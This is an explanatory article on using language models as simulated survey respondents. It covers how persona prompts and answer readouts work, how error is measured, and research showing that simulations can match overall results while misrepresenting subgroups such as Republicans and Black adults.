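# Testing simulated survey respondents by subgroup and on new questions

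## What is a simulated survey respondent, and how is one scored?

A simulated survey respondent is a language model that answers survey questions as if it were a particular person or a member of a particular group. A researcher gives the model a description of that person or group, a question and the permitted answers, then records the output in place of a human answer. Repeating this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions produces a simulated survey. Researchers and vendors also call this silicon sampling or synthetic sampling.

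Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they cost less than surveying people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts them. Verasight is a survey firm with an interest in human panels. A language model returns its answers within minutes, but they may not resemble what people would have said, and how closely they do can differ from one group of people to the next.

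### Origins and present uses

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023) gave the idea its influential form, using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3's biases vary with the demographic context, as opinions vary among real groups, so a suitable description could draw out the answers typical of the group described. Other researchers had often treated a model's biases as the same in every answer. Argyle and colleagues named this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relations among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. To test it, they turned the records of participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters dating back to 1948, into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3 complete each one with a vote. The simulated vote shares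 came close to the surveyed ones, with the weakest agreement among pure independents, who lean toward neither party.

Cummins (2025) notes in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* that the paper had more than 1,300 citations by 2025. He also varied the set-up of such simulations and found that results differ widely with the wording of the input and the choice of model. One of his tests compared simulations with a real half-sample at predicting correlations in the other half. The set-ups that beat the half-sample most often mostly used little or no demographic information, which calls into question the method's premise that the description of the respondent makes the simulated answers accurate.

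The practice has spread anyway. *Frontiers in Making up People*, a sceptical post by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026), mentions multiple startups and hundreds of research papers. Two of the companies, Aaru and Electric Twin, presented their simulated polls at an Oxford conference described in *AI polls are fake polls*. In market research, a method that the firm PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive reproduced how people ranked personal-care products by intent to buy. Across 57 surveys, its accuracy reached about 90 percent of the reliability with which people repeat their own answers, according to the review in *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). Political scientists, including Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) in *Polling Without People*, have tried using simulated respondents to forecast the 2026 US midterm elections.

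Political campaigns can run simulated focus groups. Claudio Novelli, a researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), considers them acceptable for internal brainstorming but far too risky for deciding whether a party should enter an alliance.

Established pollsters are more cautious. Gallup is testing simulated respondents with the company Simile and sees possible uses in trying out questionnaire items and refining hypotheses before fieldwork, but it rules them out for its published population estimates (Marlar and Ritter, *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*). Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Pew tested the method in an experiment and concluded that such surveys do a poor job of estimating the public mood (Smith and colleagues, 2026,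 *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

### The persona prompt

The text that tells the model whom to answer as is the persona prompt. An invented but typical one, with its question attached, might read:

> You are a 45-year-old Black woman living in Ohio. You finished high school, your household income is about $40,000 a year, and you usually vote for the Democratic Party.
>
> How important is it to you that your town has a public library?
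> A: Not at all important. B: Slightly important. C: Fairly important. D: Very important.
>
> Reply with one letter.

Prompt wording varies a lot. Many studies that follow Argyle and colleagues keep the first-person role-play. Others describe a whole group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats". Others cast the model as an observer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) had the model predict each person's response as a political scientist would.

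A demographic persona is built from a prompt that lists only attributes such as age, race and party. Two 45-year-old Democratic women in Ohio with the same recorded attributes would therefore get the same persona. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each from the attributes and personal values of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the output with that participant's own answers to 15 attitude questions. The personas approximated the typical answer for a profile more closely than they matched the individual's answers. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the simulated answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated average answer of people who share the profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

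A digital twin draws on more detail about one real person. The researcher gives the model that person's earlier survey answers, or an interview with them, and the model predicts what they would say next. Gallup built its simulated respondents this way, from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. The extra detail can improve accuracy. In a 2024 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, which the research notes *AI-generated survey data* summarise, agents built from two-hour interviews reached a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on a standard US social survey, compared with 0.71 for demographic personas. These scores are relative to how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks, however. Suchecki and Florès also cite 19 preregistered studies in which twins' answers correlated with their human counterparts'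 at only about 0.2 on average.

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on real survey data that pairs descriptions and questions with the answers people gave. This adjusts the model's internal parameters to fit those answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. A model's conditioning data are the real human answers it receives, in the prompt or in training, before it predicts others.

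### Reading out an answer

Surveys usually measure the share of a group that picks each option. Researchers can get these shares from a language model in several ways, and the method they choose affects the result.

The most literal method is to simulate one person per call. The model picks one option for each persona, and the researcher counts the replies. If 1,000 personas describe a group and 400 of the replies are C, the simulated share for C is 40 percent. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested this counting method in a pilot study. Some of the variety among replies comes from differences among the personas, and some comes from the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Most survey simulations set it to 0.7, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. At temperature zero, the model produces its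 most probable answer.

Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model to state a percentage for every option, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". One call can then cover a whole group. The researcher can also collect percentages for each persona separately and average them.

The remaining method uses the probabilities a language model computes for every candidate word or letter before it produces one. The researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D just as the model is about to answer, and treats them as the shares of the group that would choose each option. This takes a single call to the model and involves no random draw, but some providers reveal only the probabilities of the top few candidates.

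Meister and colleagues compared these methods on the same questions, scoring each by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated and real results to match. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average, and its letter probabilities by 0.550. Giving every option an equal share would have been off by 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than this baseline with stated percentages and worse with letter probabilities. A small experiment with a biased coin may explain the difference. The prompt contained the coin's exact bias, but the probabilities for "heads" and "tails" still did not match it, while the stated percentages came much closer. Letter probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, especially in models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) therefore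 uses letter probabilities only for base models, which have not had this further training, and stated percentages for the rest.

The largest comparison, by Ahnert and colleagues, covers 32 million simulated answers from ten models on political surveys in the United States and Germany. On most of the surveys, having the model choose one option matched individuals best. For matching groups, having the model state percentages worked consistently well. Compared with using the probabilities of the first word or letter, it cut the total variation distance by about 0.22 on a 2017 German election survey and 0.30 on its 2025 successor, but on 2016 US vote choice the gain was too small to tell from zero. With the probability method, rewording or reordering the options also often changed the most probable answer, even in the larger models.

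*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the one with the highest letter probability on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. A model can therefore describe a group fairly well and still answer differently when it plays a member of that group. This makes a good score for stated percentages weak evidence that a product that simulates people one at a time is accurate.

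### Measuring the error

Much of the vocabulary for scoring comes from *Assessing Generalization for Subpopulation Representative Modeling via In-Context Learning* (Simmons and Savinov, 2024). A response variable is a survey question whose answers the model has to predict. A subpopulation, or group, is the people who share one or more recorded attributes, such as an age band or a religion. A cell is one exact combination of attributes and the real respondents who fit it. Simmons and Savinov used six attributes from the ANES, and their 4,397 respondents fell into 220 cells, about 20 people per cell. Fidelity is how closely the simulated answers match the answers real people gave.

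Their own measure of error is the mean absolute error. For each response variable $v$ in a set $V$, take the group's real average answer $y_v$ and the simulated average $\hat{y}_v$, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \left|\hat{y}_v - y_v\right|$$

This suits their data, in which people rated political and social groups from 0 to 100. For questions with a few fixed options, most researchers compare the full set of shares. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the real and simulated shares choosing option $k$ out of $n$, the total variation distance is

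$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|P_k - Q_k\right|$$

The factor of one half prevents double counting, since every respondent who moves leaves one option and joins another. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far respondents move. It uses running totals, where $F_P(k)$ is the real share choosing option $k$ or any option below it, and $F_Q(k)$ is the simulated equivalent.

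$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left|F_P(k) - F_Q(k)\right|$$

Suppose the first row below shows how real members of a group answer the library question, with the options numbered 1 to 4. The "bunched" simulation concentrates its answers on C, the "shifted" one moves the most enthusiastic people to the opposite end, and the last row gives every option an equal share. All the figures are invented.

| | A | B | C | D | Average | Absolute error of the average | Total variation | Wasserstein |
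|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.9 | | | |
| Bunched | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Shifted | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

For the bunched simulation, the gaps between real and simulated shares are 10, 0, 30 and 20 points. They add up to 60, and half of that is 30 percent, or 0.30. The running totals are 10, 30 and 70 percent for real people and 0, 20 and 90 percent for the simulation, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. With only one question, the mean absolute error is just the gap between the two averages, which is zero. (Some studies average the gaps in the option shares instead, which here gives 15 points.)

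Different measures rank the simulations differently. The bunched simulation matches the real average exactly, even though it has no respondents who think the library is unimportant and only a third as many who think it is very important. Total variation gives it the same score as the shifted simulation, which moves 30 percent of the group from one extreme to the other. The Wasserstein distance gives the two different scores, but it requires answer options with a natural order, which a list of candidates doesn't have. Ahnert and colleagues therefore use total variation for vote choice and the Wasserstein distance for agree–disagree scales.

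Equal shares have the lowest total variation in the table, even though they use no knowledge of the group. A raw distance therefore means little without a baseline. Hu and colleagues include one in their score, where 0 means no better than equal shares and 100 means a perfect match. Liu and colleagues came across the problem in real data. They rescaled the Wasserstein distance so that 1 is a perfect match, and compared one model's stated percentages with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the prompt named no country and the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options.

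All of these measures require human answers for comparison. As Simmons and Savinov point out, a user who already has a group's answers to a question gains little by simulating them. Simulation would be useful mainly for predicting answers that nobody has collected, either to new questions or from new groups. A close match on answers that were in the model's prompt or training data does not show that it can predict uncollected ones.

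## How can a simulated survey be right overall and wrong about its groups?

The overall result of a survey is an average of its groups' results, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. The overall error of a simulation is the same kind of average, so an overestimate in one group can offset an underestimate in another. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population, $h_g$ is the real support for a proposal in that group and $s_g$ is the simulated support, then

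$$\text{overall error} = \sum_g w_g\,(s_g - h_g)$$

Suppose a town consists of three groups, and a researcher simulates each group's support for a new library. The figures are hypothetical, and the last two columns are for a comparison explained below.

| Group | Share of town | Real support | Simulated support | Error | Effect on total | Flat baseline | Error of flat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
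| A | 60% | 50 | 54 | +4 | +2.4 | 52 | +2 |
| B | 25% | 70 | 66 | −4 | −1.0 | 52 | −18 |
| C | 15% | 30 | 20 | −10 | −1.5 | 52 | +22 |
| Whole town | 100% | 52.0 | 51.9 | | −0.1 | 52.0 | |
| Average size of group error | | | | 6 | | | 14 |

The simulated total differs from the real one by 0.1 points, while the group figures are off by 6 points on average. The overestimate in group A adds 2.4 points to the total, and the underestimates in B and C subtract 2.5.

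A large error in a small group barely changes the total. Group C has the largest error but moves the total by only 1.5 points. In a group that makes up 2 percent of the population, an error of 30 points would move it by 0.6 points. When Verasight tested digital twins, approval of Donald Trump was off by about four points overall and by as much as 30 in small subgroups. The firm's first test of simulated respondents had an average error of about 4 points overall and more than 10 by subgroup, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*. Some of the error in the smallest groups is probably noise in the human answers.

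Scores for groups can have the same weakness if they weight each group by its population. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, had GPT-4 answer an ANES question on abortion as 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. They scored the chance that a randomly drawn simulated answer matches a randomly drawn real one from the same group. The highest possible score comes from always giving a group's most common answer. GPT-4 scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.77, or 71 percent, when every group counted equally, and 0.49 out of 0.56, or 88 percent, when groups were weighted by population. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the groups averaged only about 16 respondents, and a sample that small can look more unanimous than the group it came from.

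The formula also assumes that the researcher calculates the total from the group results. Real survey data always add up in this way, but a language model's answers may not. In the same experiment, when the persona specified no more than sex, race and education, GPT-4's most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the persona also specified religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Accuracy for women was about 0.5 when the persona gave only their sex, but about 0.35 when Li and colleagues combined the results from the detailed personas into a figure for all women. A good result for a broad group is therefore no evidence about the narrower groups within it.

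### The flat baseline

Group errors also need a baseline for comparison. The flat baseline is the prediction that every group answers as the whole population does. In the example, it assigns 52 percent support to all three groups. This gets the total exactly right, but the group errors average 14 points. The simulation's group errors average 6 points, so it reflects some real information about how the groups differ.

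On another question, the same 6-point error could be a poor result. If real support in the three groups were 50, 55 and 55 percent, the town's total would still be 52, but the flat baseline's average group error would be only about 2.7 points. A researcher would then get more accurate group estimates by using the town's total for every group than by using the simulation.

Current models often fail this test. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) gave three leading models personas based on sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment, and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' group answers were less accurate than a flat baseline that used the survey average for every group. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) used four World Values Survey questions and up to 687 cells drawn from five countries. The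 flat baseline matched or beat the simulation in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method of reading out answers. Matt Ratto is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

The baseline has an advantage because it uses the real overall average, which the model has to guess. A simulation that put every group in the town 15 points too high would lose to the flat baseline, even though it got the differences between groups right. da Silva and colleagues therefore tested the differences separately. For every pair of cells, they measured how far apart the answers were in the survey and in the simulation, then correlated the two sets of distances. A score of 1 means the same pairs are relatively close or far apart in both, and 0 means no correspondence. The median score was 0.06, so a wrong overall level can't fully explain why the simulation lost to the baseline.

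They also constructed three toy simulations that reproduce a population's overall answers perfectly. The first gives every group the same answers, the second exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has differences of the right size but between the wrong groups. All three have nearly the same average error per group. A user therefore can't identify the kind of mistake a simulation makes from a group score, even one with a baseline.

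### Averages over questions, and questions scored alone

Most studies also average over questions, which can hide large errors on a few of them. If a simulation misses a group's answers by 2 points on 18 questions and by 25 points on two others, its average error is 4.3 points. That average would badly mislead a user who needs one of those two questions. In Verasight's tests, errors were small on frequently asked, polarised questions such as Trump's approval rating and much larger on less polarised or new ones.

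Scoring each question separately can also hide errors in how a person's answers go together. Suppose half of a group wants a new library and the tax to pay for it, and the other half wants neither. A simulation that chose every answer at random could match the 50 percent support for each proposal and so score perfectly on both questions. But only a quarter of its respondents would support both proposals, and half would support one without the other, which no real member of the group does.

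Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, distinguish three properties that such a score can fail to separate. Marginal fidelity means that the simulated spread of answers matches the real spread. Structural fidelity means that the relations between variables match, such as how strongly age or trust in science predicts an answer. Individual fidelity means that each simulated respondent answers like the particular person it is modelled on. A simulation can have one of these without the others. The flat baseline, for example, has perfect marginal fidelity for the whole population but no structural fidelity, because no attribute in it predicts any answer.

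### What experiments have found

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, that simulated respondents can get averages right and the relationships between variables wrong. They took 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and gave ChatGPT 3.5 a persona for each, including party, ideology and interest in politics. They generated 30 simulated respondents per person, and each rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Eleven of these ratings could be compared with ratings in the ANES.

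The simulated averages fell within one standard deviation of the real ones, a loose standard because one standard deviation was around 20 points. The order of the groups from least to most liked was also mostly the same. But the simulated ratings varied too little from person to person. When Bisbee and colleagues separated respondents by party and race, they found differences of 10 to 20 points between simulated and real ratings, which the overall averages had hidden. For example, simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did.

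They then ran regressions, which estimate how much each attribute is associated with a rating when the other attributes stay the same. Forty-eight percent of the coefficients differed significantly between the simulated and real data, and 32 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. In those cases, a researcher using the simulated data would have concluded that an attribute goes with warmer feelings when it really goes with colder ones, or the reverse.

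Exaggerated differences and too little variation in simulated data can also lead researchers to plan a real survey with too few respondents. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in hostility between the parties since 2012. They got 129 using the real data and 16 using the simulated data.

Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 still get such relations wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent in the simulations. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports exaggerated differences between groups.

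Choi and colleagues measured all three kinds of fidelity on one survey, in which 1,466 South Koreans judged the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. They set aside 74 respondents as a pilot sample and tried to predict the answers of the other 1,392 from their demographics, attitudes and media use. They calculated a discernment score for each person, which is the person's average accuracy rating for true claims minus their average for false ones.

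In the table below, structural fidelity compares how 12 characteristics correlate with discernment in the real and simulated data. It equals 1 only if every correlation has the right direction and size. Marginal fidelity is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated discernment scores, and individual fidelity is the correlation between people's real and simulated scores.

| Method | Structural (1 is best) | Marginal (0 is best) | Individual (1 is best) |
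|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, all claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Persona, one claim per prompt | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Persona and five pilot respondents, all claims in one prompt | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Persona and five pilot respondents, one claim per prompt | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, writes out its answers | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, with a classifier that picks the answer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

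The method that used five pilot respondents as examples and put all claims in one prompt had the second-best marginal fidelity and the worst structural fidelity. Asking about one claim at a time, with the same number of examples, produced averages that nearly matched those of real people. On a four-point scale, the simulated averages were 2.02 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones, against 2.04 and 3.13 among real people. Yet the method's correlation with individuals' discernment was only 0.27. The best method reached 0.37, which still accounts for just 14 percent of the variation between people.

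The best method's structural score also fell from 0.85 overall to 0.40 among conservatives. Choi and colleagues treat this drop as suggestive because the subgroups were small. The ranking of methods is also uncertain because it comes from one pilot sample and one training run per fine-tuned model.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, examined whole sets of answers. They took 100 questions each from the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES, and grouped the real respondents by up to eight attributes into cells of at least 100 people. Six models each simulated 100 respondents per cell, answering one question at a time with up to three of the same simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt.

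Kumagae and Kaneko treat each respondent as a point defined by all 100 answers. For every real respondent they find the nearest simulated one, and they take the distance within which 95 percent of real respondents have such a neighbour. They divide this by the same distance measured among real people. With $H$ for the human respondents and $G$ for the generated ones, the respondent coverage gap is

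$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as close to the real ones as a second sample of people would be. Higher values mean that some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model with related answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
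| Each answer drawn independently from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, after correcting the shares | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Before correction, all six models did worse than drawing each answer independently, the method that produced impossible combinations in the library example. Adjusting the models' answers to match the real shares on every question improved the results, but they were still worse than those from independent drawing. Some models' respondents clustered around typical profiles, while others' had combinations of answers far from those of any real person. Generating 10,000 respondents per cell instead of 100 helped three of the models, but they still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey.

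The comparison favors the two statistical baselines, since Kumagae and Kaneko fitted and scored them on the same people. Larger models and longer answer histories sometimes let the language models match or slightly outperform independent draws, but never outperform the statistical model with related answers.

Conventional scores showed almost none of this. On the World Values Survey, the average distance per question was between 0.08 and 0.11 for the second human sample, the baselines and the corrected models. On a published score for correlations between questions, independent draws scored 0.994, while two halves of the human data scored 0.995 against each other. That score compares patterns across cells, so it doesn't change when the answers are shuffled among the members of a cell.

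### When is the overall figure enough?

A user who wants only the overall figure can ignore errors about groups that cancel out, provided the population is fixed and someone has already compared the total with human answers to the same question. This is also reasonable for similar questions if the total has been accurate on many of them. But the total itself has to be accurate, and in 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (the root-mean-square error), compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*.

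The defence fails when the mix of groups changes. Suppose the researcher applies the library results to a second town, where groups A, B and C make up 20, 30 and 50 percent of residents and each group has the same views as in the first town. Real support there is 46.0 percent and simulated support is 40.6, so the error grows from 0.1 points to 5.4. The flat baseline would still predict 52 and miss by 6. Similarly, a simulation that matches all adults can get an election wrong, because some groups vote more than others. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) recommends post-stratification for population estimates, which means weighting each group's simulated answer by the group's share of the target population. The weighted estimates are reliable for different populations only if the simulated answers are reliable for each group.

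The errors can also stop cancelling when the question changes. If the simulation overestimated support by 4, 4 and 10 points in the original town's three groups, the errors would be the same size as before, but the total would be too high by 4.9 points. On a question that nobody has put to real people, the user cannot tell whether the errors cancel.

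## Which groups do simulations misrepresent, and in which direction?

In US studies, simulations tend to be least accurate for Republicans, Black adults, and people with little education or income. Some of these studies find that simulations exaggerate the differences between groups, while others find that they understate them.

*Missing the Margins* (2025), a systematic literature review, found that 29 percent of papers on whether language models represent human populations conclude that they do. Of those papers, 30 percent compared neither several demographic groups nor subgroups within a single group.

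### Errors by party, race and social position

In a September 2026 experiment, the Pew Research Center compared digital twins with real panel members by race, age and party. Pew built each twin from a panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers and drew one answer per question, according to Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) in *Necessary for What*. Smith and colleagues found that the twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously.

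*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026, working draft) tested about 30 models, and every one was less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The models played individual respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, and answered 30 policy questions on topics such as abortion, guns, immigration and health care. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, had a median error of 8.4 points for Democrats and 24.2 for Republicans. The lowest error any model achieved for Republicans was 19.0 points.

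Shor and colleagues give a finer breakdown for one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column is the share of the 30 questions on which the simulated and real majorities were on the same side.

| Group | Respondents | Average error (points) | Right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| Democrats | 7,701 | 17.6 | 90% |
| Independents | 5,168 | 16.7 | 70% |
| Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
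| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 83% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The errors for the three party groups, weighted by group size, average 20.6 points, twice the error for respondents as a whole. About half of the error therefore cancels out when the groups are combined.

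Shor and colleagues conclude that accuracy drops substantially for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, although it predicted Black Republicans' majority answer correctly on only half of the questions. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided, so an error of the same size more often makes the predicted majority wrong. The human figures, based on 121 respondents, are also uncertain by up to 9 points either way.

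Such figures also depend on details of the prompt. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. Simulated support differed by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question. A difference of a few points between two groups in a single run may therefore be due to the prompt, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans is usually larger and has the same direction in every model.

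Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, found a similar contrast between overall and group error in its first report, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025). The report compared simulated with human answers about Donald Trump's approval and about which party people would support for Congress. Morris reports an average overall error of between 4 and 23 points, depending on the model. The average error for demographic groups was 8 points, somewhat lower than in Verasight's second report. The 8 points presumably describe one of the better models, since the average of group errors, weighted by group size, can't be smaller than the overall error. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) includes a passage from the first report that gives an error of 15 points for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump and notes that the models almost never answered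 "don't know", which about 3 percent of people did.

Ratto's audit of ten surveys covers health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Three leading models did worse than the flat baseline. Across all questions, the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

Three of these studies found that simulations are less accurate for Black respondents or for racial minorities as a whole. The draft by Shor and colleagues found this for Democrats and independents but not for Republicans, and in its figures party matters much more than race. The evidence on Republicans comes from Pew and from Shor and colleagues. Ratto's audit did not group respondents by party, so it neither supports nor contradicts that evidence.

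### Groups that look too much alike

Survey reports often describe differences between groups, for example that Catholics support a policy more than atheists do. Wang and colleagues tested how many such findings a simulation would reproduce. They used answers from 1,000 members of Pew's panel to 63 questions about economic inequality in 2019, and from 1,513 Americans to 27 questions about national identity for the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) in 2023. Eleven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 15 demographic attributes and eight survey answers for a person, then predicted that person's answer to another question.

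Wang and colleagues compared pairs of groups on each question and kept the cases in which the real groups clearly differed by at least 5 points. This left 1,281 differences in the Pew data and 1,268 in the ISSP data. In the Pew data, the median model reproduced 42 percent of them and missed 55 percent. When a model showed a clear difference, its direction was wrong about one time in nine. Simulated differences were typically about a fifth as large as the real ones, with a median ratio of 0.21 in both surveys.

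Logistic regression, a conventional statistical model, did much better with the same information. Wang and colleagues fitted it to other panel members' answers to each question. It missed 19 percent of the differences, and its median ratio was 0.74 in the Pew data and 0.55 in the ISSP data. The comparison favours the regression, which requires human answers to the question it predicts. But it shows that the profiles and earlier answers contained much more information about group differences than the language models used.

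Some of the errors would reverse or largely erase a published finding. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models put atheists higher. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. In the survey, Americans of Mexican origin attached more importance to American ancestry than those of English origin did, but six models showed the opposite.

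The models were least accurate on differences by religion and ethnic origin. About a quarter of the clear differences they showed between religious groups in the Pew data went in the wrong direction, as did almost half of those between ethnic origins in the ISSP data. Simulated differences between income groups were much more accurate, at 0.71 of their real size.

The income result is compatible with Ratto's finding that models are less accurate for people on low incomes, because a simulation can get the difference between two groups right and still be wrong about both.

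### Do simulations exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

Wang and colleagues use "flattening" to mean that differences between groups shrink toward zero. Janssen and Anderies (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, also found flattening when they gave six models the profiles of 978 survey respondents. Pew, Shor and colleagues, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* found the opposite, that simulations exaggerate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and 16 from the World Values Survey.

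| Study | How the models answered | Effect on group differences |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | One drawn answer per twin | Exaggerated |
| Shor and colleagues | One answer per persona | Gap between parties exaggerated |
| *When Synthetic Users Fail* | One answer, or stated percentages | Exaggerated |
| Ratto | Persona prompts | Exaggerated or flattened, depending on topic |
| Wang and colleagues | Probabilities of the answer options | Mostly flattened |
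| Janssen and Anderies | Respondent profiles | Flattened |

Part of the disagreement comes from different measures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* mainly measures the share of variation in answers that a person's group accounts for. For confidence in banks, political views account for about 1.5 percent of the variation among real people and up to 67 percent in the simulations. This share can rise because the groups' answers move apart or because answers within each group become more alike.

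Suppose two equally large groups of real respondents give average answers of 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point scale. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, group membership accounts for 1 percent of the variation in answers. If a simulation reproduces both averages but has a standard deviation of only 0.5 within each group, membership accounts for about 4 percent. Researchers who measure this share would conclude that the simulation exaggerates the group difference, even though the difference between the averages is accurate.

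Simulations of US politics appear to make both errors. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) concludes from three political surveys that simulated publics are more polarised than real ones but less varied within each party. Giving simulated members of the same party stable differences from one another helped, but adding random noise to the answers did not fix the problem.

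*When Synthetic Users Fail* also measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest support, and found that simulations made it two to four times too large. That is probably an overestimate, because the simulated gaps come from about 100 personas per question and the human gaps from thousands of people, and chance tends to widen the gap in small samples. Small samples also inflate the share of variation that an attribute appears to explain. Among 100 people, an attribute with five categories and no real effect would appear to explain about 4 percent. Chance can't explain a jump from 1.5 to 67 percent, but it could explain much of the smaller excesses.

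The studies also compared different pairs of groups. Wang and colleagues kept only differences that exist among real people, so their results leave out any difference that a model invents between two groups that agree. *When Synthetic Users Fail* looked for invented differences and found that in up to 41 percent of cases in the World Values Survey, a model showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less. The same model could therefore shrink most real differences and still invent others.

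### One answer per persona or a distribution

Measurement does not explain everything, and the way researchers collect the answers may also distort the differences between groups. If the model gives every persona the most common answer in its group, it exaggerates differences when the groups' majorities disagree and erases them when the majorities agree. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a new library. Simulated support is then 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second, so a 20-point gap becomes 100 points. If real support is 80 and 60 percent, simulated support is 100 percent in both groups and the gap disappears. Giving only the most common answer would also produce near-unanimous answers like those Pew found.

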